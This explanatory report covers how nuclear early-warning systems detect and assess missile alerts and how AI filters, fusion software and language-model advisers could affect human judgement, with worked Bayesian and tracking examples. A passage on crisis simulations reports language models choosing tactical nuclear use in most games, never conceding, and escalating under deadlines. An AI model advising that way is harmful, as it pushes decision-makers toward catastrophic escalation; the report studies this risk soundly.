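# How AI decision support shapes human judgement during nuclear early-warning alerts

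## How a missile alert is detected and assessed

A nuclear early-warning system is the set of satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect and assess a possible missile attack. The United States and Russia have operated such systems since the Cold War, and China is now developing one. Their purpose is to warn a head of state before missiles land, and they have little time to do it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a missile can reach the United States in 30 minutes from the other side of the world, or in 15 minutes from a submarine closer to the country.

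An early-warning system can fail by warning of an attack that isn't happening (a false alarm) or by giving no warning of a real one (a missed attack). Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A crew that reports every faint signal will miss little but raise many false alarms, while waiting for certainty reduces false alarms but may delay the warning of a real attack until it is too late.

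People judge the alert at each stage using the output of software, without seeing the missiles themselves. Software that gathers, combines or interprets information for a human decision-maker is called decision support. It includes both the program that turns satellite readings into a missile track and the display in front of a general. People can trust such output too readily, following it without checking it or despite contrary evidence. This tendency is called automation bias. An example would be a duty officer who believed a screen full of incoming missiles while staff at the radar sites were reporting by telephone that they had detected no missiles.

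### From rocket plume to assessment

A ballistic missile burns its engines only at the start of its flight and coasts the rest of the way. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer who became a persistent critic of quick-launch plans, puts the burn at four to seven minutes for a Russian missile. During those minutes, an infrared satellite in geostationary orbit, more than 22,000 miles up, can detect the hot exhaust plume.

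Ground radars detect a missile later than satellites do, because they rely on radio echoes and get none from a missile still below their horizon. The radars were built first, however. *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?* (DeGering, 2016) dates the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System to 1959, when its designers hoped for 15 to 25 minutes' notice of a Soviet attack over the North Pole. The United States added satellites because radar crews could not observe the launches.

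Strategic Instruction 534-16 is the most detailed official account of what then happens to the data. U.S. Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, issued the 111-page document in 2011 and released it with redactions in 2018. Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and cautions that newer rules may have replaced it. The broad design seems to have lasted, since the U.S. Space Force (2022) still gave its space warning units the same two jobs, missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions, within the same overall system.

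Strategic Command divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch or nuclear explosion from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using the missile's origin and heading to work out whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means sending the result to the command centers. Operators can adjust the trade-off between each task and the rate of anomalous reports, but Strategic Command says the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

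Crews and computers at a control station at Buckley, in Colorado, do much of the processing of satellite data, merging the readings into reports of events. Combining reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is happening is called fusion. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns both countries of air and missile attack on North America, then fuses the satellite and radar reports. DeGering explains that NORAD's commander gives the US president and the Canadian prime minister the official assessment of whether the continent is under attack. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a further layer in which software presents the detected launch alongside intelligence reports and live communications, so that commanders can compare courses of action. They expect militaries to use AI mainly in this layer and in the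 warning stage before it.

Staff confer by telephone while the sensor data are being transmitted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* described the routine as it stood in 1985. When sensors picked up a launch, NORAD's command director called the sensor sites, and the Pentagon's command center opened a Missile Display Conference, a telephone call among the main command posts. On that call, the director soon told the others whether the launch threatened North America. If it might, officers moved up to a Threat Assessment Conference. The level above that was a Missile Attack Conference. A case from March 1980 illustrates what it took to move up a level. Launches from a site in the Kurile Islands, in the Soviet Far East, were not unusual, but the "fan" of one missile's track, presumably the area where it might still land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the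 Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference and later ended it. Odom (1980) informed the White House the next day in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

Nearly everything these crews see is harmless. Hayes says crews at Buckley see six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift, and hundreds in a day during wars such as the one between Iran and Israel in June 2025. There are no public figures for how many events the crews now dismiss each day. In the 1980s, only six events went as far as a threat assessment, even though display conferences had more than doubled from their late-1970s level.

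How much doubt a crew may pass along depends on who will receive the report. For short-range missiles in a regional war, Strategic Command follows a policy confusingly called "assured" warning. Crews report as fast as possible and accept more false reports, because troops need every second to take cover. Operators on that regional network must normally take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice, but in a crisis the site commander may waive the second. For an attack on North America the standard is the opposite, and the instruction repeatedly calls for "unambiguous" information. Hayes finds this the weakest part of the document. He argues that real information usually arrives degraded, and that procedures that assume otherwise are "likely often misleading if not delusional".

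### Why the rule asks for two kinds of sensor

The main protection against false alarms is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, must confirm an attack warning. In the American system these are normally infrared satellites, which detect heat, and ground radars, which detect echoes.

Two sensors that work on different physical principles are more useful than two of the same kind, because sensors of one kind share weaknesses. Sun glare that resembles a rocket plume in one infrared satellite's data may also resemble one in another's, but it doesn't produce a radar echo. A radar may pick up an orbiting satellite on a path that looks threatening, but that satellite has no burning engine for an infrared sensor to detect. Both kinds of sensor would report the same nonexistent attack only if two unrelated errors happened at about the same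 time and matched each other.

Strategic Command also prefers to have two infrared satellites view the same plume from different angles, which it calls stereo coverage. This helps crews locate the missile and identify its type, but it doesn't satisfy the rule because both satellites measure heat. Pairing infrared sensors with sensors that detect nuclear explosions does satisfy it. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes this pairing, in which a flash at the end of an infrared track leaves no doubt that the missile was carrying a nuclear warhead. However, this confirmation comes only when the warhead detonates.

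The rule depends on sensor coverage. Strategic Command rates each type of sensor green when it covers at least 75 percent of a threat area, yellow from 25 to 75 percent, and red below 25 percent, so a green rating can still leave a quarter of the area without that sensor. Newer weapons widen the gaps in coverage. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American think tank on air and space power, warns that ground radars cannot track low-flying hypersonic missiles early enough to give warning, which would leave satellite reports without the usual confirmation from radar. Blair thinks that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. The rule is also aimed at sensor errors, but errors can arise later, in the computers that process and pass on the reports. This happened in the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980,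 which the National Security Archive, a publisher of declassified records, has documented.

### The one-word report and the half-hour timeline

Blair's timeline follows an attack by Russian land-based missiles, with the minutes counted from their launch.

| Minutes after launch | What happens, according to Blair |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects a plume and transmits the data to NORAD, Strategic Command and the Pentagon |
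| 4 | Warning crews at NORAD and Strategic Command report their confidence in a nuclear missile threat to North America: no, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If the word is medium or high, officers alert the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses, and recommends one |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; crews confirm the attack and computers update the predicted targets |
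| 10 to 17 | The president hears the updates and deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives the Pentagon war room a decision and proves their identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The war room sends out the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Missile crews check the order, unlock their missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode on the United States |

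American submarines would begin firing at 35 to 40 minutes. Bombers would need eight to twelve hours.

The report at minute four is a confidence score, a single number or word that expresses a system's confidence in its assessment. Warning crews were giving such scores long before anyone proposed that an AI system do so. Here the score is a human judgement, which the crew forms from processed data in about three minutes. It is also very coarse. The scale has no "low", and "medium" and "high" have the same consequence, so for the call to the president the crew is choosing between "no" and anything else. The score also doesn't include the reasons for it. "Medium" could mean one satellite with a poor view or two good views of something odd, and the person at the other end of the line would have to ask which.

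The call goes out between minutes four and nine, and the radars report between minutes 10 and 15. On this timeline, the assessment that triggers the call rests on infrared detection alone, and the commander's briefing can be over before any radar has confirmed a missile. Dual phenomenology therefore protects only the president's decision, and that protection is limited because, if the radars report at minute 15, the president has about two minutes left to use their findings.

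A submarine attack would leave even less time to respond. With a flight time of 15 minutes, the first warheads would land while the president in Blair's timeline was still deliberating. A U.S. Senate committee print of about 1980 noted that submarine missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the whole warning system might work for only a very short time. The satellites and coastal radars sent their data directly to all four major command posts.

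Some of these details are better documented than others. Official documents describe the infrared and radar network, the rule of dual phenomenology, the three tasks of detection, discrimination and notification, and NORAD's part in the assessment. The minute marks, the scale of no, medium and high, and the rule that medium or high triggers the call come from Blair, who had launched missiles in training and studied nuclear command for decades but cites no document for them. Hayes's long analysis of the 2011 instruction doesn't mention the scale, but it quotes a passage about events "assessed as YES". The official vocabulary therefore includes one-word assessments, but this doesn't confirm Blair's three grades. Blair also describes a looser process than the table suggests. In his account, the formal route to the president goes through the secretary of defense, but Strategic Command might open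 the conference on its own, or its commander might call the president's cell phone.

### Launch under attack

The hurry comes from launch under attack, the option of firing one's own missiles on warning, before incoming warheads arrive. Many writers call this "launch on warning", and the National Security Archive (2019) notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War. In Blair's timeline, the American missiles are out of their silos just as the first Russian warheads arrive. Silos can't move and an enemy knows where they are, so a president who waits may lose the missiles inside. Without this option, a warning would still help get bombers into the air and leaders to safety, but nobody would have to decide within minutes whether to trust it enough to start a nuclear war.

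Around 1960, planners at the US National Security Council observed that a president could call back bombers but not missiles, and judged it essential never to launch missiles on a false warning. The option of launching on warning still entered the US war plan in the late 1970s. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, supported it as a deterrent, reasoning that Soviet leaders would see little point in attacking silos that might be empty by the time their warheads arrived. William Odom, the White House aide who reported the Kurile launches, argued unsuccessfully in 1979 for cancelling it, writing that warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would in any case hit empty Soviet silos. Under President Reagan's directive on the subject, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launching on warning but would deliberately leave Soviet planners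 unsure whether it might.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes a continuing dispute over the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Critics believe that a fatal miscalculation is most likely to come from one person with minutes to decide. Defenders answer that the president does not have to launch on a warning and that the country has other nuclear forces that would survive a first strike.

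### How Russia and China differ

Russia uses the same two kinds of sensor but has fewer satellites. *Early warning*, a status page that the analyst Pavel Podvig maintains, lists four as possibly operational in January 2026 and suggests that reliable detection would probably take ten. Russian alarms also differ in content. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the system grades an alarm by size, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The General Staff therefore learns how large the attack appears to be but not how likely it is to be real.

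Once the General Staff's command center has validated the alarm, its duty officer sets up a conference call that is believed to include the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This switches on the channels for sending a launch order, which physically can't carry one in peacetime, but it doesn't launch anything. In the Soviet procedure, the General Staff then waited for firm proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so leaders could act on a doubtful warning without committing themselves to war.

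Analysts disagree about whether Russia still waits. Its published doctrine of 2020 allows nuclear use on "reliable data" about a ballistic missile launch, and a 2024 revision extends this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that this wording is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that Russia still follows the old procedure. Blair argued that launch on warning had become central to Russian planning. The evidence for Podvig's reading is more detailed, but much of it comes from memoirs and interviews about the Soviet period.

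China is moving toward the American model, under the name "early warning counterstrike". According to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command center in three to four minutes, close to Blair's figure for the American crews. Outsiders know much less about what happens after that. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that Chinese specialists are well aware of the danger. In the army's newspaper, one cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation. It also reports that the head of an office at the missile force's research academy recently won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

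## What AI is being asked to do with warning data

Computers have helped to sort warning data since the first missile-warning radars, which relied on automated processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered echoes (Hays, *On the Precipice*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). By the 1970s, software was also recognizing the infrared signatures of missile plumes. The recent change is machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples, such as records of past launches and false tracks.

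Militaries could use machine learning to filter data from one kind of sensor, to combine reports from many sources, or to summarize a situation and advise on it. A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text, would probably do the last job. These uses are at different stages. The U.S. Space Force has paid for a filter but doesn't seem to have announced whether it is in service. The Pentagon asked companies for a system to combine reports in September 2026. No government has publicly confirmed using a language model to assess a nuclear warning.

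### Filtering false missile tracks

The American defense company Northrop Grumman developed the filter, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, for the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of US missile-warning satellites. The idea won $3 million in an internal competition at Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) gives the total budget as $5.4 million.

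Space Force staff were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, according to Sodders, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply only five or six real events a month, whereas Hayes describes six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift, so the two accounts probably count different things. A "false alarm" here means only a track that isn't a missile, and almost none of these come close to prompting a threat conference. The number of false alarms is likely to grow, because more sensitive satellites detect more harmless heat sources as well as more missiles.

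The software compares dozens of features of each track, including its speed, motion and altitude, with those of known missiles. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could remove 80 percent of the false ones without discarding any real events. At the quoted ratio, that would still leave 240 false tracks for every real one.

The zero is harder to interpret because Sodders doesn't say how many of the tracks were real. If the sample had the same mix as the crews' daily work, only about 83 were. Even if a filter loses none of 83 real missiles, its true loss rate could be as high as one in 28, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The developers may well have included more real launches. But they can't have included a real nuclear attack, and missing one is a worse mistake for an early-warning filter than letting through a false track.

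Accounts also differ on what the operator would see. Sodders describes software that reduces the number of false events "presented to operators". A Northrop director told C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, in January 2024 that the system would mark a track as probably not a missile and still show it to a person, who would decide. Labelling tracks saves the crew less work than hiding them, but it lets the crew overrule the software's mistakes, which nobody can do if the track is hidden.

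According to both accounts, the software was due in early 2025. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop appears to have confirmed since then that it arrived. The crews at Buckley did accept other new processing software on September 23, 2025, as part of FORGE, a program to modernize the ground systems for missile-warning satellites. Space Operations Command, which ran those crews, promised more accuracy and a faster pace but didn't mention machine learning or the false-track filter in its announcement. The filter may be running without publicity, or it may be late or cancelled.

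### Fusing many sources

The most detailed public description of what the Pentagon wants from data fusion is a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on September 24, 2026. The unit wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should also attribute events to particular actors or weapons, and find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone".

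The Defense Innovation Unit's request covers space and missile threats in general. It never mentions nuclear weapons and is not for a nuclear launch system. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports on it as a missile-defense project, for a field in which operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The request is still relevant to nuclear warning because satellites and radars that detect missiles serve both missile defense and nuclear warning, and any part of the Department of War could use a follow-on contract. The unit doesn't appear to have announced a winner by early December.

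The software must display data within five seconds of receiving it, with two seconds as the goal. It must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to about five gigabytes, or roughly 200 times as much. A real attack would presumably cause such a burst. The unit favors companies that can prove their product stays under two seconds at that load, but it doesn't require this proof.

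Every output must come with "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". Provenance is the record of which sensors and processing steps produced an assessment. In principle, this would improve on the one-word report in Blair's timeline, because an officer could look up the basis for a "medium" without telephoning to ask. However, the unit doesn't define "confidence score" or specify how closely the score must match how often the software is right. Companies must give the government documentation for evaluating their models and training data, so officials could test this later.

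The unit also leaves open how much of the work a person will do. The alerts must suit an analyst who handles each one, a supervisor who watches and can step in, or a fully automated process. The two required outputs are a display for operators and a direct data link to drive automated command-and-control software. There are good reasons to want that link for missile defense, where an interceptor may have to launch within seconds. If a nuclear command later adopted the same product, it would have to decide whether to switch the link off.

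### Summarizing and advising with language models

The case for using a language model in a crisis is that it can read far more reports than a staff officer can and summarize them in a few sentences. Hays describes a related idea, in which AI tools would simulate an adversary's reactions and point out options that commanders had overlooked. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is much more wary. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he considers language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote that, but his main worry doesn't depend on how good they are. An analyst may use a chatbot for a routine assessment, a colleague may draw on that assessment in a nuclear briefing, and the people at the briefing may never learn that a model was involved.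 Shanahan wants staff to disclose any such use. Opportunities for such use are growing. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had nearly two million users by August 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, although all-out strategic attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give way, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because an adviser during a warning alert would also have little time. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds,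 Atalan and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, used a simpler test in which seven models chose between responses to 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some models, such as Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B, recommended escalation considerably more often than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to Russia and China. Newer models have replaced all of these, and neither project asked a model to interpret warning data or measured its effect on a human decision-maker. However, the results do suggest that the advice a commander receives could depend on which model the military had bought and how the scenario was worded.

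### How far nuclear commands have gone

U.S. Strategic Command has said publicly that it wants AI. In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024), who then led the command, said it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond to complex, urgent situations. He also called for research into how errors might spread from one AI model to another, and into AI that enters nuclear decisions indirectly. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the same annual conference in August 2026 that the United States must fuse space sensors with intelligence sources to detect threats better. According to GovCIO Media, he also wants AI for decision support and quick wargaming, with humans still making the key decisions. Cotton complained of incompatible data formats and long waits for permission to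 operate new systems, and Correll complained of intelligence stuck inside separate agencies.

These are statements of intent, and adoption has lagged behind. Hays notes that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They saw some continuing work, such as AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but most of the department's AI effort was going into planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work.

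Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. For the United States, this is hard to reconcile with Cotton's speech or his March 2025 testimony about "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The disagreement may be over the word "directly". A tool that prepares a briefing for the head of Strategic Command isn't part of the launch procedure, but it could affect what the president hears. Shanahan also thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter neighboring systems, such as conventional sensors and intelligence networks. Much less is public about other countries. Russia and China publish little about their warning software, so the absence of public evidence is weak evidence of restraint.

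### Fewer false alarms or new mistakes

Supporters mainly hope AI will reduce false alarms. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, leaving time for longer conferences with more people. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that software could monitor the sensors themselves for unusual readings that suggest a fault. This could be valuable because technical failures have caused several false alarms.

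AI could save more time in a false alarm than in a real attack. If software identifies a false alarm in the second minute, nobody has to wake the president. In a real attack, faster processing saves little time because it cannot delay the missiles or make radar confirmation come sooner. A display that updates within five seconds is of limited help to a crew that, on Blair's timeline, spends about three minutes forming its assessment. Hays warns that faster processing might tempt commanders to act before radar confirmation arrives.

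The other objections concern errors that AI might add. A model learns from past data, but little relevant data exists on nuclear crises and none on a large nuclear attack. Mennesson and Harjani make this point in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, and warn that a system that does well in simulations may struggle in real use. An enemy might also tamper with the training data. Agahi doubts that software good at detecting launches would understand the political context that makes a launch threatening or harmless. Shanahan fears that AI will give leaders false confidence in their information, and that automation bias will be worst when time is short.

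Agahi's main example of misplaced trust is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The strike killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the US military used AI to identify targets. Misplaced trust in AI may be only part of the explanation. Newsweek (November 2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and warnings that had been ignored, and the Pentagon had yet to release its findings.

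The balance of these arguments differs between the three uses. Engineers can test a filter on thousands of recorded tracks and count its mistakes, so its benefits are the easiest to demonstrate. They can test a fusion system on ordinary launches, but they have to simulate attacks. When a language model advises on a crisis, there is often no agreed right answer to test it against. Hays's risk ratings follow roughly the same order. He rates monitoring sensor health as low risk, software that sorts and prioritizes information for commanders as medium, and opaque models that assess threats and cut into human decision time as high.

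### Pledges of human control

Nearly all of the promises governments have made about AI and nuclear weapons concern the decision to launch. In November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain and France use a broader formula, which covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, and Cotton used similar words to the Senate in 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further and calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it isn't binding and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits, while Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss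 the matter among themselves first. None of these texts defines human control or sets standards for the software that filters, fuses and scores a warning. A president who alone decided to launch because of a mistaken confidence score would still have kept the American-Chinese pledge. An officer who read the score and passed it on might satisfy even the British and French wording.

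## How sensor reports are combined into one estimate

Software calculates a confidence score in several steps. It detects possible objects in each sensor's readings, matches reports of the same object, tracks and classifies that object, and then combines the evidence for and against an attack. A mistake in an early step affects all the later ones. If the software wrongly matches a radar echo from an orbiting satellite with a hot spot in infrared data, the crew will see what looks like confirmation from two sensors of a missile that doesn't exist.

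Much of the American warning network is classified, as Saltini and colleagues point out, and its exact algorithms aren't public. But engineers face the same problems in self-driving cars and drones, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains the standard methods.

### From a faint signal to a track

Every sensor produces some random noise, so detection software ignores any reading below a chosen threshold. A common method is to choose an acceptable rate of false detections and set the threshold to produce it. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) uses this method to model an infrared satellite in geostationary orbit, allowing one false detection per million readings. The signal from an intercontinental missile's plume is about 780,000 times as strong as the noise, and the modeled satellite detects it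 practically every time. It detects the airframe of an SR-71 spy plane, whose signal is 7.8 times as strong as the noise, 99.9 percent of the time. It almost never detects a civilian jet, which gives off a tenth as much heat as the SR-71.

If the noise follows a bell curve, one false detection per million readings corresponds to a threshold of about 4.75 times the noise level. The satellite would miss a source of exactly that strength half the time. Lowering the threshold to 3.1 times the noise level would raise the detection rate for that source to 95 percent, but also allow one false detection per thousand readings. A sensor that takes a million readings per scan would then produce about 1,000 false detections each time instead of one.

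In this model, the trade-off hardly affects large missiles, because their plumes are so bright, but it matters more for faint targets such as cruise missiles. A threshold also can't remove sunlight reflected off clouds, which is a real signal and may be as bright as a plume. Software has to reject it later, for example by checking whether it moves like a missile.

The software matches new readings to a known object by predicting where the object should be and considering only readings near that point, a step engineers call gating. It measures nearness relative to the expected error, so a less certain prediction gets a wider gate. If several readings fall inside the gate, the software can choose the best overall fit, average over the possibilities, or keep several competing tracks until later readings fit one best. Keeping several tracks works well when many objects are close together, but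 it delays the answer.

Matching satellite and radar reports is especially hard because the two sensors usually observe a missile at different times. On Blair's timeline, several minutes pass between the end of the engine burn and the first radar detection, and the software has to predict the missile's path during that gap. An error of 50 meters per second in the estimated speed at burnout would put the prediction off by about 18 kilometers after six minutes. A wider gate allows for this error but also admits more unrelated objects. The software must also use the time of each measurement, not the time the report arrived, because a one-second error would misplace a missile coasting at seven kilometers per second by seven kilometers.

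The usual tracking method is the Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts an object's position, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and corrects the prediction. It gives more weight to more precise sensors. Suppose one sensor has a typical error of one kilometer and another has three. If their errors are independent, the filter gives the more precise sensor nine times the weight, and the combined estimate has a typical error of about 0.95 kilometers.

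Software typically confirms a track only after several detections, such as three in five scans. Suppose noise produces a reading in the right place in one scan out of 100. Noise would pass this test only about once in 100,000 attempts, while a real object that the sensor detects in 90 percent of scans would pass 99 percent of the time. Confirmation therefore takes at least three scans. The test works this well only if the errors in different scans are independent, but glare from clouds may last through all five.

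Once there is a track, the software uses the object's speed, brightness and path to help classify it, for example as a ballistic missile, a space launch or a satellite. Saltini and colleagues write that at this stage the system automatically generates an alert if the data meet further thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path. They add that in the United States an alert requires detections from two independent sensor systems. In Blair's account, officers may call the president on infrared evidence alone, so "alert" may refer to different stages in the two accounts.

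### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It starts from the prior probability, which is how likely analysts judged an attack to be before the new sensor report arrived. Each report then has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if there is an attack than if there is none. The rule is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

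odds after two reports = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2

Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent of each other.

In this invented example, the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000. A satellite system raises an alarm with probability 0.99 if there is an attack and 0.001 if there isn't, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 990. After the alarm, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 101, or a probability of about 1 percent. A radar then confirms the alarm. The probability of this confirmation is 0.95 if there is an attack and 0.001 if there isn't, a likelihood ratio of 950, so the probability of an attack rises to about 90 percent.

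Even with such a good satellite system, an alarm leaves a 99 percent chance that there is no attack, because attacks are so rare. Out of 100 million occasions like this one, 1,000 would be real attacks. The satellite system would detect 990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. The radar would confirm about 940 of the detected attacks and 100 of the false alarms, so about 90 percent of the confirmed alarms would be real.

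Now suppose a single cause can trigger false alarms in both sensors, so that the radar confirms one in ten of the satellite system's false alarms. The radar's likelihood ratio drops from 950 to 9.5, and the same two reports give a probability of only about 9 percent. The crew would see the same screen as before, and the problem might not show up in the radar's overall record. The satellite system gives a false alarm on only one occasion in a thousand, so the radar could confirm a tenth of those alarms and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 0.001.

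Dual phenomenology makes such shared causes less likely, but it doesn't protect against a faulty computer that handles both sensors' data. It also doesn't help with a harmless rocket, such as one carrying a satellite into orbit, because the rocket produces both a plume and an echo, so both sensors would correctly report it.

The result also depends heavily on the prior probability. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the probability of an attack would be:

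| Prior probability | After the satellite alarm | After independent radar confirmation | After radar confirmation that may share the satellite's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 90% |

During a crisis, analysts might reasonably raise the prior probability a hundredfold. They would then consider a satellite alarm as likely to be real as false, when on a quiet day they would have considered it almost certainly false. Nobody can calculate the right prior from past cases, because there has never been a large nuclear attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, notes that probabilities based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy". It asks how analysts should treat uncertainty about the probabilities themselves when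 a mistake could start a nuclear war. One simple answer is to show decision-makers the results for several priors, as in the table.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) apply the same reasoning to an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to warn a superior of an imminent attack or wait for more evidence. The analyst updates a prior probability with signals that may be independent or correlated. Cyber alerts and intercepted communications can serve as such signals. If unusual silence on a military network is twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary day, its likelihood ratio is two. Such ratios are mostly guesses, whereas engineers can measure a satellite's false-alarm rate from its record.

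Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack, and when to act on it depends on how bad each possible error would be. If failing to alert the president to a real attack would be 1,000 times as bad as alerting them to a false one, it makes sense to call at any probability above about 0.1 percent. In the main example, the satellite alarm alone would justify that call. A decision to launch would need a far higher threshold, because a mistaken launch would be catastrophic.

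### Counting the same evidence twice

The worst case of correlated error is double counting, in which the software treats two feeds from the same source as independent. Suppose a satellite alarm reaches a command center directly and again inside an intelligence summary. The software multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 twice instead of once, which gives a probability of 91 percent instead of 1 percent. That is slightly higher than the correct figure for alarms from a satellite and an independent radar, although only one sensor has detected anything.

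People can make the same mistake. The warning crews at NORAD and Strategic Command work from the same satellite data, so their agreement gives some protection against one crew misreading the data but none against a fault in the satellite.

Most real cases fall between complete independence and exact repetition. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula for reports whose errors are equally large, follow a bell curve and have the same correlation ρ with each other. Such a set of k reports is worth

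k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, three reports are worth about 1.4. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of reports is worth no more than two. Adding more sensors of the same kind may therefore help much less than their number suggests.

Double counting can also build up if two centers keep exchanging estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) calls this circular reasoning. For example, suppose two centers each estimate a missile's position with a typical error of two kilometers, and each treats every message from the other as new evidence. After four messages, the stated error falls to 0.7 kilometers. If the original estimates were independent, combining them without double counting would reduce the error to 1.4 kilometers at best.

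The simplest protection against counting a report twice is to record where each report came from, so that software can discard exact copies. Centers can also send each other only the information they have added since their last common estimate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* shows that, under standard assumptions, adding up these increments gives the same result as sending all the raw data to one place. But every center must know which common estimate the others started from.

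When nobody knows how far two estimates depend on each other, engineers can use covariance intersection. A matrix P describes the size and direction of an estimate's likely error, and its inverse, P⁻¹, measures how much information the estimate contains. Treating two estimates as independent means adding their information in full. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

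The software chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that makes the combined error as small as possible. Because the weights add up to one, shared information cannot count twice.

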